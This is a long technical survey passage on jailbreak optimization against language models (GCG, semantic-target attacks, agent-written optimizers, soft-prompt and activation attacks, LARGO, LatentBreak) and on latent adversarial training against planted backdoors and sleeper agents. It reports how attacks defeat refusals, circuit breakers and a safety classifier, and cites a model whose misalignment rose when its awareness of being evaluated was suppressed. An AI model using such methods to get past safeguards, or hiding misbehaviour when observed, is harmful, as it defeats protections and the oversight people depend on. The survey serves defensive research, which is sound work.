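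Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, propose replacing the fixed reply altogether. They define $\mathcal{Y}_\Phi$ as the set of all replies with the same harmful meaning $\Phi$, and look for a prompt $x$ that maximizes their total probability:

$$\max_x \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_\Phi} P(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list all those replies, so the search checks only the ones it generates. A keyword filter removes obvious refusals, and a judge model evaluates the rest. The attack averaged 84.43% success across 26 open models, and an improved version, SRA+, reached 99.71%.

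These figures don't show how much the new target contributes, because the attack also changes which prompts it can reach and uses no gradients. It builds its prompt from left to right, adding only tokens whose probability exceeds $1/\tau$. Since probabilities sum to one, fewer than $\tau$ tokens can qualify at each step. With $\tau = 20$, the value in the speed tests, that leaves at most 19 choices out of tens of thousands. The prompts read naturally and pass filters for improbable text, but the search can't find the strange strings that GCG can reach.

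On Llama 2 7B, the basic attack succeeded 30.33% of the time, compared with 46.25% for GCG. SRA+ reached 100% with the same semantic target. It uses Vicuna, a less restricted model, to guide the search, and it can add several tokens at a time. On this model, the gain therefore came from better proposals rather than the new target. The judge that guides the search comes from HarmBench, whose protocol Lian and colleagues also use for their final scores, so replies that the judge wrongly marks as successful may inflate the success rate.

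I still expect a semantic target to recover some scoring misses, given what RAILS found in its own history. A clean test would optimize GCG's 20 token positions for each kind of target separately and change nothing else.

### Whether the tokens or the optimizer set the limit

To tell whether a search failed because of a weak optimizer or a narrow representation, a tester can fix the token positions, the target reply and the budget, and change only how the search picks its token swaps. If a new optimizer then succeeds on a request where the old one failed, the representation already included a working attack that the old optimizer didn't find.

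*Claudini* makes this comparison with optimizers written by AI agents. Each agent received the code and results of 33 existing methods and a script that tested any new method with a fixed amount of computation. It repeatedly read the results, wrote a new variant and ran it. The agents didn't write attack strings themselves.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The search chose 30 tokens to add after a harmful query, aiming to make the model skip its reasoning and answer "safe". The agents developed their methods on a single query. They were then tested on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method (an improved GCG) succeeded on 19 of these, and the best agent-written method succeeded on 32. So a working 30-token suffix existed for at least 13 of the 21 queries on which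 the existing method failed.

Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. With a 20-token suffix, the best existing method forced a chosen word in 41 of 50 cases, even after automatic tuning of its settings. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50, although the agents had developed them on other models with random target strings. The attacks used token IDs directly, without checking that the suffixes survive conversion to text, so an attacker who can only submit text might do less well.

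The agents mostly succeeded by recombining old ideas. Two of them, running Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. It gives each position a mixture of tokens, improves the mixtures by gradient descent, and gradually narrows each one to a single token. It also rescales the gradients as they pass back through the model.

The best method against the safeguard model is closer to GCG. It tries several good swaps together, and occasionally it replaces a few tokens at random and starts again from there. A random replacement would have broken the five-token search out of its loop between "lamp" and "drum".

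*Claudini* also includes a task in which ordinary GCG's failure was certainly a practical miss, because its reachable set contained an easy solution. The search had to find 15 tokens that make a model output 10 random ones. Since the input is longer than the output, it could contain the required tokens and an instruction to repeat them. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed this within eight attempts and started its search from the target itself, which brought the average loss down to 0.04 on new targets for one Qwen model. Ordinary GCG's loss on that model was 7.62.

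An optimizer that does better on average may not do better on every model. Across five models, the two best agent-written methods had an average loss of 1.85 on the random-token task, compared with 4.43 for GCG and 9.24 for AutoPrompt. But on Llama 2, neither beat ordinary GCG, and GCG with tuned settings beat both.

RAILS did badly on this task, with a loss of 13.01, although its basic version roughly matched GCG in the test by Nurlanov and colleagues, at 42% to 45%. The tasks may explain the difference. A model is already fairly likely to say "Sure, here is", so random swaps can produce that response, whereas ten unrelated tokens give a search without gradients very little guidance. *Claudini* also removed the judges and other special-purpose parts from the methods it compared, and it warns that a low rank in its comparison doesn't mean a method is weak.

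Using gradients also makes it harder to optimize against several models with different vocabularies, because the search can't simply add up their gradients. RAILS instead passes each candidate to every model as text, so it could optimize against Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together. The resulting suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 82.9% of requests, compared with 53.5% for GCG's.

The starting string also affects the result. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) found that GCG runs on different requests gradually push the model's activations in much the same direction, away from refusal. They therefore prepared a few attacks in advance and started each new search from the one with the lowest initial loss, which raised success rates and saved computation. The finding also suggests that repeated GCG runs may keep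 exposing the same weakness, much as a collapsed language-model attacker does.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues called current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommended attacks that work directly on text. The later results suggest that the optimizers caused some of that unreliability, so a failed GCG run is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. Even the best method in *Claudini* failed on eight of the 40 weapons queries, and it may have missed working suffixes for some of them.

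## Perturbing the model's internal activations

An activation search avoids the trouble that token searches have with gradients, because it can change the numbers inside the model by any amount.

Suppose the tester cuts the model at layer $l$. The lower part, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens into an array of activations with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The upper part, $g$, turns that array into a reply. The search adds an array $\delta$ of the same shape and limits its size:

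$$g\big(f(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The search can have one of two goals, which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, set side by side. An untargeted search pushes the model away from a good reply $y$, while a targeted search pushes it towards a particular bad reply $\tilde{y}$:

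$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

In the codeword game, $y$ might be "I can't share that" and $\tilde{y}$ might be "The codeword is marigold". In an untargeted search, the tester doesn't need to know the failure in advance. But a perturbation that makes the model output gibberish also makes the good reply less likely, so the search can score well without causing anything harmful.

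Both versions usually run projected gradient descent. In the targeted case, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\big(1,\ \epsilon / \|\delta\|\big).$$

Each step moves $\delta$ downhill by $\eta$ times the gradient, or uphill if the search is untargeted. If this makes $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$. One backward pass gives the gradient for every entry of $\delta$, which the search can follow directly. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses only ten steps per attack.

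Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. Casper and colleagues perturb one layer and keep the result within the range of activations in the current batch of ordinary inputs, so that the attack doesn't drift into an irrelevant region. They also tried a distance measure that accounts for some neurons varying more than others, but it made no clear difference.

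### Embedding attacks and soft prompts

If the cut comes directly after the embedding table, $f$ only looks up each token's row, and the search is an embedding attack. One version shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move by its own $\delta_i$, up to 5% to 10% of the average size of a token embedding.

Another version leaves the prompt alone and appends extra vectors, often called a soft prompt. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) put no limit on these vectors, so they can lie far from every real token. If $e$ stands for the appended vectors, each step changes every entry by the same amount $\alpha$:

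$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}\big).$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, as in GCG.

The embedding attack succeeded on every request against all five models in the comparison. Two of them had circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts the model when its activations resemble those behind a harmful reply. The text attacks tested on those two succeeded at most 23.3% of the time on one and never on the other. Schwinn and colleagues ran the embedding attack for 2,000 steps on these models instead of the usual 200. They also checked 20 replies during the attack and counted a success if any was harmful.

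### Whether activations contain every text attack

Any text attack produces some set of activations. If a search over activations covered every set that text can produce, and its optimizer were perfect, a failed search would show that no text attack works either.

At the embedding layer this is nearly right. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the original prompt, and let $x'$ be any other prompt of the same length. Then

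$$\delta = E(x') - E(x)$$

turns one into the other. In the same way, 20 unrestricted soft-prompt vectors include every 20-token suffix that GCG could write. They don't include longer suffixes.

A norm bound removes almost all of these texts, because a tightly bounded search can hardly change any words. Suppose two token embeddings have the same length $r$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. They are $r\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart, so a search with radius $0.1r$ can swap one for the other only if $c$ is at least 0.995. Unrelated tokens, with $c$ near zero, are about $1.41r$ apart, which is 14 times the largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues use and 28 times the smallest.

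Training on such small perturbations may still protect a model against adversarial text that the perturbations could never produce. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. However, the inputs in the proof are real numbers, which an attacker can change slightly, while replacing one token with another is never a slight change.

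Deeper in the model, the reply causes a further problem. The search can again choose $\delta = f(x') - f(x)$, which gives the upper layers exactly the prompt activations that $x'$ would have produced. But Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, because the attacker and the model train on different replies to the same prompt. Each token of the reply also has to pass through the lower layers. At position $j > n$ and layer $k \le l$, it computes

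$$\mathrm{Attn}^k\big(X_{\le j}^{k-1}\big),$$

and the prompt rows in $X_{\le j}^{k-1}$ still come from $x$, since the perturbation acts only after layer $l$.

The first token of the reply is correct because the model predicts it from the last prompt position, which the search controls. From the second token on, the upper layers receive prompt rows that match $x'$ and reply rows that the lower layers computed using $x$. If $x'$ asks for an answer in French and the lower layers normally pass that request to each token of the reply, the perturbed model might begin in French and drift back into English.

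Another perturbation may make up for this, since the upper layers also read the altered prompt rows, but there is no guarantee that one exists. Perturbing the reply positions as well would restore the guarantee for prompts of equal length, as long as nothing limits the size of the change. The cap used by Casper and colleagues does limit it, and so excludes any text that pushes an activation beyond the range seen in the batch.

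A small bound on the perturbation excludes nearly all text. But with no bound, at least at the embedding layer, the search broke every model that Schwinn and colleagues compared, including one that had resisted all the text attacks tried on it. The success of an unbounded search therefore doesn't distinguish models that are weak against text attacks from models that are strong.

### States that no text produces

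An unbounded search breaks so many models partly because it can use activations that no prompt would cause, and almost all possible activations are of this kind. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are $128{,}000^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens. If each activation vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible vectors at every position. Prompts of $n$ tokens can therefore produce at most a fraction of about $2^{-65{,}519n}$ of the possible arrays of $n$ vectors.

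We can't tell from the count whether a particular perturbation lands on one of the rare arrays that text can produce. Two recent papers address that question with the same piece of mathematics. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. The squared distance between the two activation vectors is a real-analytic, and so very smooth, function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore miss the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

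Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their proof that different prompts produce different activations assumes exact arithmetic, and they list quantization, or rounding to a small set of values, among the exceptions. On a real machine, some long prompts must share an activation vector, because there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than the $2^{65{,}536}$ vectors that one position can hold.

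Because different prompts produce different activations, Nikolaou and colleagues could also build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, keeps that token, and moves to the next position.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends the proof to activation steering, which adds the same vector $v$ at every position. Researchers usually get $v$ by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another, such as harmless prompts from harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. An attacker can choose a vector that makes the activations at one position match those of some other prompt, but the activations at the next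 position then almost surely differ.

An exact match is a very strict standard. Adding a billionth to one activation would also almost surely give a state that no prompt produces, though the reply would hardly ever change. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write that no prompt can produce the steered *behaviour*, which is more than they prove. They leave near matches to future work, so the case for a practical gap depends on their experiments.

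Researchers steered three small models with two vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that adds an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt, which the model then answered normally.

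SipIt assumes that the prompt has the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tested longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The model could also copy a steered reply word for word when told to, again with different activations. Text can therefore lead to the same output as steering without reproducing the steered activations.

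Part of the mismatch comes from using the same vector at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering whose strength differs from token to token. An instruction at the start of a prompt changes the activations of each later token by a different amount. A perturbation can imitate this if it has a separate vector for each token, but not if it uses one constant vector.

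### A search in two dimensions

A small example has both problems. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with embeddings at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (3,3). The model fails whenever the coordinates $x$ and $y$ add up to more than 1.5. The search starts from the token at (0,0) and can move at most 1.2 away. Its objective is to increase $x + y$, whose gradient is (1,1) everywhere.

With a step size of 0.4, the first step reaches (0.4, 0.4), where the sum is 0.8. The second reaches (0.8, 0.8), where the sum is 1.6 and the model fails. If the search continues, the third step reaches (1.2, 1.2). That point is 1.70 from the start, so the projection pulls it back to about (0.85, 0.85), where the sum is 1.70, the highest possible within the radius.

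| Token | Sum of coordinates | Does the model fail? | Distance from the start | Distance from (0.85, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | No | 0 | 1.20 |
| (1,0) | 1 | No | 1 | 0.86 |
| (0,1) | 1 | No | 1 | 0.86 |
| (3,3) | 6 | Yes | 4.24 | 3.04 |

The search reports a failure near (0.85, 0.85), but the two tokens nearest that point are both safe. The token that breaks the model, at (3, 3), is 4.24 from the start, far outside the radius, so it is a structural miss for this search. A tester who repaired the region around (0.85, 0.85) might leave the failure at (3, 3) unfixed.

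Changing the radius doesn't solve this. Below 1.06, the search finds no failures, so the model looks safe. Between 1.06 and 4.24, it finds only failing points that aren't tokens. Above 4.24, the circle includes the real failure at (3,3) along with all the false ones, and a search that stops at the first failure still stops at (0.8, 0.8). A search that continues to the edge of a circle of radius 4.25 ends right beside (3,3), but only because (3,3) happens to lie in the direction of the gradient.

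### What such a failure proves

How much a failure proves depends partly on where the search perturbs the model. A failure caused by perturbing the last activation vector proves almost nothing. Let $w$ be the column of the output matrix $W_U$ for the first token of "marigold". Adding $t \cdot w$ to the last activation vector raises this token's score by $t\|w\|^2$ and changes the score of a token with column $w'$ by $t\, w \cdot w'$. If the columns have similar lengths, a large enough $t$ gives this token the highest score. This works even if the system prompt contains no codeword, because the perturbation itself supplies the answer.

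Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether a model had forgotten something. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions about the books. They optimized the attack to produce an affirmative opening, without using the answers. The attack still produced considerably more correct answers than asking the questions directly. Apart from lucky guesses, that information must have come from the model's weights, whether or not any text prompt could retrieve it.

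Whether the failure is also a danger depends on who can modify the activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the attack, so the failure is a danger for that model even without a text prompt that triggers it. A user who can only send text to a closed model needs a prompt that causes the same failure, and an activation search doesn't provide one.

Mishra and colleagues show how much the results of a text attack and steering can differ. They made Llama 3 8B begin its replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". It continued without a stock refusal phrase for 93% of the requests, and steering raised that to 99%. For a version of the model that other researchers had trained on perturbed activations, the figures were 0% and 91%. An attacker limited to text may be unable to cause many of the failures that steering caused in that version. But a single simple text attack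 is a weak test, and a better one might succeed.

An activation state that no prompt produces exactly can still resemble one the model will enter in real use. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic used steering to suppress a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated. The model had given almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but with one steering vector its misalignment rate reached 8%. Steering can approximate real use in this way when it is hard to write a prompt that the model won't recognize as a test. But the steering may also have changed something else in the model, in which case the 8% would be partly an artefact.

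### Turning a perturbation back into text

The surest way to rule out a false alarm is to find text that causes the same failure. The simplest method is to replace each optimized vector with the nearest token embedding, but the attack usually stops working when this is done. Zou and colleagues tested two methods of this general kind, and both failed on every string they tried.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a single vector, placed before a maths problem, that was optimized to keep a reasoning model reasoning indefinitely. The search maximizes the probability of words like "Wait" and "But" after each full stop or question mark in the model's reasoning. On 50 school maths problems, one model reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector, compared with 2% of the time without it. Replacing the vector with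 its nearest token typically returned the loss to its level before optimization.

They tried several repairs:

- Random noise during the optimization was meant to produce a vector that tolerates being moved. The search still converged with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of embedding entries, but the projected token didn't work.
- Projecting onto the nearest token every 300 steps and then resuming made the loss jump each time, and the jumps didn't shrink.
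- Measuring "nearest" differently, or reducing the number of dimensions first, didn't help either.

Surprisingly, the vector still works after this much noise is added, but not after it is moved to a token. This is probably because random noise in thousands of dimensions barely changes the vector along the few directions the attack depends on, while moving to a token removes what the optimization added. In the two-dimensional example, moving from (0.85, 0.85) to (1, 0) sets the second coordinate to zero, and the failure disappears.

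The failed projection also doesn't prove that no token works, since it tests only the closest one. For a one-token prefix, trying all 128,000 entries of a typical vocabulary would show whether any token works, with half as many tests as a standard GCG run.

Zhang and colleagues instead overwrote the embedding of a rare token in the model with the optimized vector, so that typing the token triggers the endless reasoning. In the two-dimensional picture, they moved a token to the place where the search had found a failure. The attack worked every time on four models, but it requires an attacker who can alter a model before others use it.

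Continuous optimization can produce a working text attack if the search includes the conversion from embeddings to tokens from the start. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) optimizes embeddings with an added penalty and gets tokens that jailbreak the model. Two of the agent-written methods in *Claudini* also include the conversion in the search.

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) uses the target model to convert optimized vectors into text. It first optimizes a soft prompt of 200 vectors for one harmful request, then gives those vectors to the same model as if they were a user message and asks for a summary. The model writes a fluent paragraph, often on an unrelated subject such as a software update or a delivery date, and LARGO appends it to the original request. If the model still refuses, LARGO starts the next optimization from the paragraph's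 embeddings, for up to 15 rounds.

On one set of 200 requests, LARGO succeeded 42% of the time against Llama 2 7B, 51% against Llama 2 13B and 79% against Phi-3. With suffixes of the same length, GCG's rates were 39%, 20% and 54.5%. A reply counted as a success if it contained keywords from the request and no refusal phrase. Under a stricter judge, the rates against Llama 2 7B fell to 28% for LARGO and 25.5% for GCG, so the two were close on that model.

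Li and colleagues tested whether any irrelevant text would confuse the model as well as LARGO's innocent-looking paragraphs do. They had the models turn random vectors into text, and the resulting paragraphs worked only 2% to 5.5% of the time. They don't say how many random paragraphs they tried per request. If it was one, the comparison is unfair to the random text, because LARGO could test up to 15. At those rates, at least one of 15 independent random paragraphs would succeed on about 26%, 32% and 57% of requests. LARGO's results are still higher, so the optimization probably helps, but by less than the raw difference in success rates.

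LARGO tests its final candidates as text, so a success can't be a false alarm of the kind in the two-dimensional example. It doesn't show that the original vectors had an equivalent in text, since the paragraph has different embeddings and can work for different reasons. The text can be tried on other models, but the vectors can't be transferred directly because each model has its own embedding space. Paragraphs that broke Llama 2 13B also broke Llama 2 7B 31% of the time and Qwen 2.5 14B 9% of the time.

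### Using activations only to keep score

A search can also get guidance from activations without ever changing them. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, begin by averaging the target model's activations over 128 harmless prompts at a chosen layer $l$, which gives a centre $\mu$. They then replace words in a harmful request to bring its activations $z^{(l)}(p)$ closer to that centre, as measured by

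$$\big\| z^{(l)}(p) - \mu \big\|_2 .$$

For each word in the prompt, a language model suggests up to 20 substitutes. LatentBreak accepts one if it reduces the distance and a second model agrees that the request still means the same thing. After the last word, LatentBreak sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. LatentBreak repeats this process up to 30 times.

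The candidates are ordinary sentences, so this is a search over text with an activation-based score. It can reach few prompts compared with the other searches, because it can't add a story, a false claim of authority or a strange suffix. Even so, a ten-word request with 20 substitutes for each word has about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ versions in the first round alone, and the search tests at most 6,000 over all 30 rounds. It also rejects any substitution that increases the distance from the centre, so it misses rewordings that it could reach only by first moving away.

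Compared with token searches, LatentBreak did best where those searches rarely worked. Against a Mistral model with circuit breakers, it succeeded on 23.9% of requests, while none of the four other white-box attacks exceeded 1.6%. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 10.7%, compared with 32.7% for GCG, but a filter for improbable text reduced GCG's rate to zero and LatentBreak's to 8.2%. LatentBreak's highest rate was 87.4%, on a Qwen model, but that model already complied with 43.4% of the unmodified requests.

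## Latent adversarial training: repairing failures nobody has found

An activation search rarely gives the tester a prompt that triggers the failure, but a developer who only wants a safer model may not need one. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer runs an activation search throughout training and teaches the model to behave well under each perturbation the search finds. Developers hope this also repairs failures whose triggers nobody knows. LAT resembles Christiano's suggestion that an adversary who can't write the triggering input could control part of the model's internal computation instead.

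### The min-max objective

Casper and colleagues choose the model's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a training prompt, $y_i$ is the good reply to it, and $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ are the lower and upper parts of the model. The inner maximum is the untargeted activation search from the previous section. The outer minimum changes the weights so that the good reply becomes likely even under the perturbation. Training alternates between the two:

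1. Run the lower layers on a batch of prompts to get their activations.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that does most damage to each reply.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to make the good replies more likely.
4. Throw the perturbations away and start again, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective, except that it perturbs the input $x_i$. Text can't change by a small amount, so Casper and colleagues perturbed the embeddings for this comparison in their language experiments.

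In latent adversarial training, the perturbations to a model's activations stand in for inputs that the developer failed to anticipate, such as a new kind of jailbreak or a backdoor's trigger. Researchers who use the method don't expect anyone to attack the finished model by editing its activations.

### Why it might repair an unknown failure

The argument for LAT needs four premises:

1. The unknown input causes the failure by activating some machinery inside the model, such as a group of neurons that respond to a trigger.
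2. A perturbation within the bound can activate the same machinery from the chosen layer.
3. The search finds a perturbation that does this.
4. Training against that perturbation disables the machinery, which leaves the real trigger with nothing to activate.

The first premise is fairly safe because every behaviour has some internal cause, although that cause may be spread across the whole network. Casper and colleagues support the second by pointing out that a model's activations are a more compressed and abstract representation of its input than the text is. Many differently worded prompts may lead to similar activations, and one perturbation could then stand in for all of them.

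The search might still miss the mechanism behind a failure, because it can also raise the loss by making the model write gibberish. Even if the search finds the mechanism, training might not disable it. Text can produce almost none of the perturbed states, so the model could learn to recognize perturbed states and behave well only in them.

### A backdoor in one number

A very small model shows how LAT can succeed or fail. Suppose the lower layers compute a single number $t$, which is 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 when the trigger is present. The upper layers give the bad reply with probability

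$$\sigma(wt - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the weight $w$ starts at 6. The model then gives the bad reply 5% of the time on ordinary prompts and 95% of the time when it sees the trigger.

Fine-tuning $w$ on ordinary prompts can't remove this backdoor, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(wt-3) \cdot t$, which is zero whenever $t$ is zero.

LAT with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can push $t$ up to 0.5, where the model gives the bad reply half the time. The gradient is now $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so training reduces $w$ for as long as the perturbation has an effect. Once $w$ is close to zero, the trigger does almost nothing. LAT has therefore repaired a failure outside the search's reachable set, since the trigger causes $t = 1$ and the search never reached that state.

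Now suppose the upper layers ignore $t$ until it passes 0.6, and give the bad reply with probability

$$\sigma\big(15 \max(0,\, t - 0.6) - 3\big).$$

On every real prompt this model behaves like the first, with the same 5% and 95%, so ordinary testing can't show which of the two LAT would repair. But pushing $t$ to 0.5 has no effect on this model, so LAT gets no gradient for the weight of 15 and leaves the backdoor intact. With $\epsilon = 1$ the failing state is within reach, but the slope at $t = 0$ is still zero, so a gradient search that starts there has no direction to follow, and the miss is now practical rather than structural.

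### Three tasks with planted failures

To find out how often LAT works on real networks, Casper and colleagues first planted backdoors in models by fine-tuning them on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the models again on clean data, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations of the activations. This second round of training did not use the triggers.

They tried several perturbation sizes and saved checkpoints during training, then plotted each checkpoint's performance on clean data against its performance under attack. The Pareto frontier joins the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures. A larger area under it means better tradeoffs for the developer to choose from. Each percentage in the table is how much more LAT improved this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

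| Task | Model | Unseen attacks or harmful text | Planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 | 68% | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification (descriptions of injuries) | DeBERTa-v3-large | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Text generation (Anthropic's preference data) | Llama 2 7B | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Text generation (BeaverTails) | Llama 2 7B | LAT better | Ordinary training better |

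The image results are the strongest. Four of the eight image backdoors used a small patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that some ordinary images contain. Casper and colleagues also tested robustness to 18 attack methods that were not used in training. After ordinary adversarial training, most checkpoints were less robust to these attacks than the model had been before. Training against one kind of attack can therefore make a model more vulnerable to others.

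LAT's advantage on the natural-feature backdoors is very small, possibly because clean training images contain those features with the correct labels, so any further training would tend to undo the backdoor. This explanation doesn't apply to patch backdoors, because the patches never appear in the clean data.

The gains on text are much smaller. For the classifier, each backdoor was a single mislabelled example that appeared 250 times in the training data, and the unseen attacks were texts that people had written to fool such a classifier. The gain may be small partly because the comparison method already perturbed the embeddings, so switching to LAT only moved the perturbation to the third of 24 layers.

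The two text-generation experiments used the same eight backdoors, each with a keyword that makes the model produce a nonsensical string. LAT removed them better with one repair dataset and worse with the other. A developer who doesn't know what backdoor to expect can't tell which dataset would give LAT the advantage.

The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked the one that performed well on both clean data and attacks, which they could do because they had the attacks and triggers to test with. A developer facing an unknown failure would have to guess the layer or tune it on other failures, and might benefit less from LAT than these results suggest.

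### When training strengthens a backdoor

Casper and colleagues found that further training with each of the three methods, including LAT, sometimes strengthened a language model's backdoor, depending on the configuration and when training stopped. The clean data never contains the trigger, so the loss doesn't measure whether the trigger's effect is shrinking or growing. The researchers noticed only because they had planted the triggers and could test them.

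Hubinger and colleagues found the same danger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of backdoors that survive safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the model was designed to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and that adversarial training could even strengthen this behaviour. A likely reason is that the training attacks lacked the trigger. A model that misbehaves only when the exact trigger is present fits such training data perfectly, so the training may teach it to be more selective about when it misbehaves.

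Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT can solve this problem. Their evidence comes from other backdoored models, and from a version of LAT that uses some knowledge about the failure.

### Aiming the search at a known kind of harm

In targeted LAT, the search pushes the model towards a particular bad reply $\tilde{y}$. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used sets of three texts: a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The search looks for the perturbation that minimizes

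$$-\log P_\delta(\tilde{y} \mid x) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $P_\delta$ is the model's probability under the perturbation. The model then trains on the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ swapped.

A model could do well on the adversarial loss by refusing everything. To prevent that, Sheshadri and colleagues added a second loss, computed on harmless requests without perturbation. For Llama 3 8B, this second loss penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers.

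They tested the result with six attacks, including prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, and many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs for each trained version.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
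|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

Targeted LAT did at least as well as plain refusal training against all six attacks, even though none of them appeared in its training. The model lost some general ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

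The untargeted version, which needs no examples of bad behaviour, was much less effective. Prefilling worked almost three times as often against it as against the model with plain refusal training, and GCG worked about twice as often. This weakens the case for LAT as a repair for unforeseen failures, because the stronger results came from searches that were given examples of the bad behaviour.

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. Under a second judge model, PAIR's success rate was 54.0% instead of 8.9% against the original Llama 3, and 9.3% instead of 3.3% against the LAT version. The ranking of the defences stayed broadly the same. After reading replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the apparent successes counted by the first judge were false positives.

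A model that resists these attacks may still be easy to jailbreak by other means. Sheshadri and colleagues got past the LAT-trained model by hand, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a question about school history. Li, Han and colleagues report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people attacking over several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that failed less than 10% of the time in automated tests.

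### R2D2 and training on token suffixes

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared LAT with robust refusal dynamic defense (R2D2), which trains on a different representation. R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached. If the representation of the training attacks matters, R2D2 should protect better against token searches than against attacks written in ordinary language.

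The results for Llama 2 7B fit this prediction. In the table, "embedding training" means refusal training while an adversary perturbs only the embeddings. The last column adds perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding training | Embedding training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
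| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
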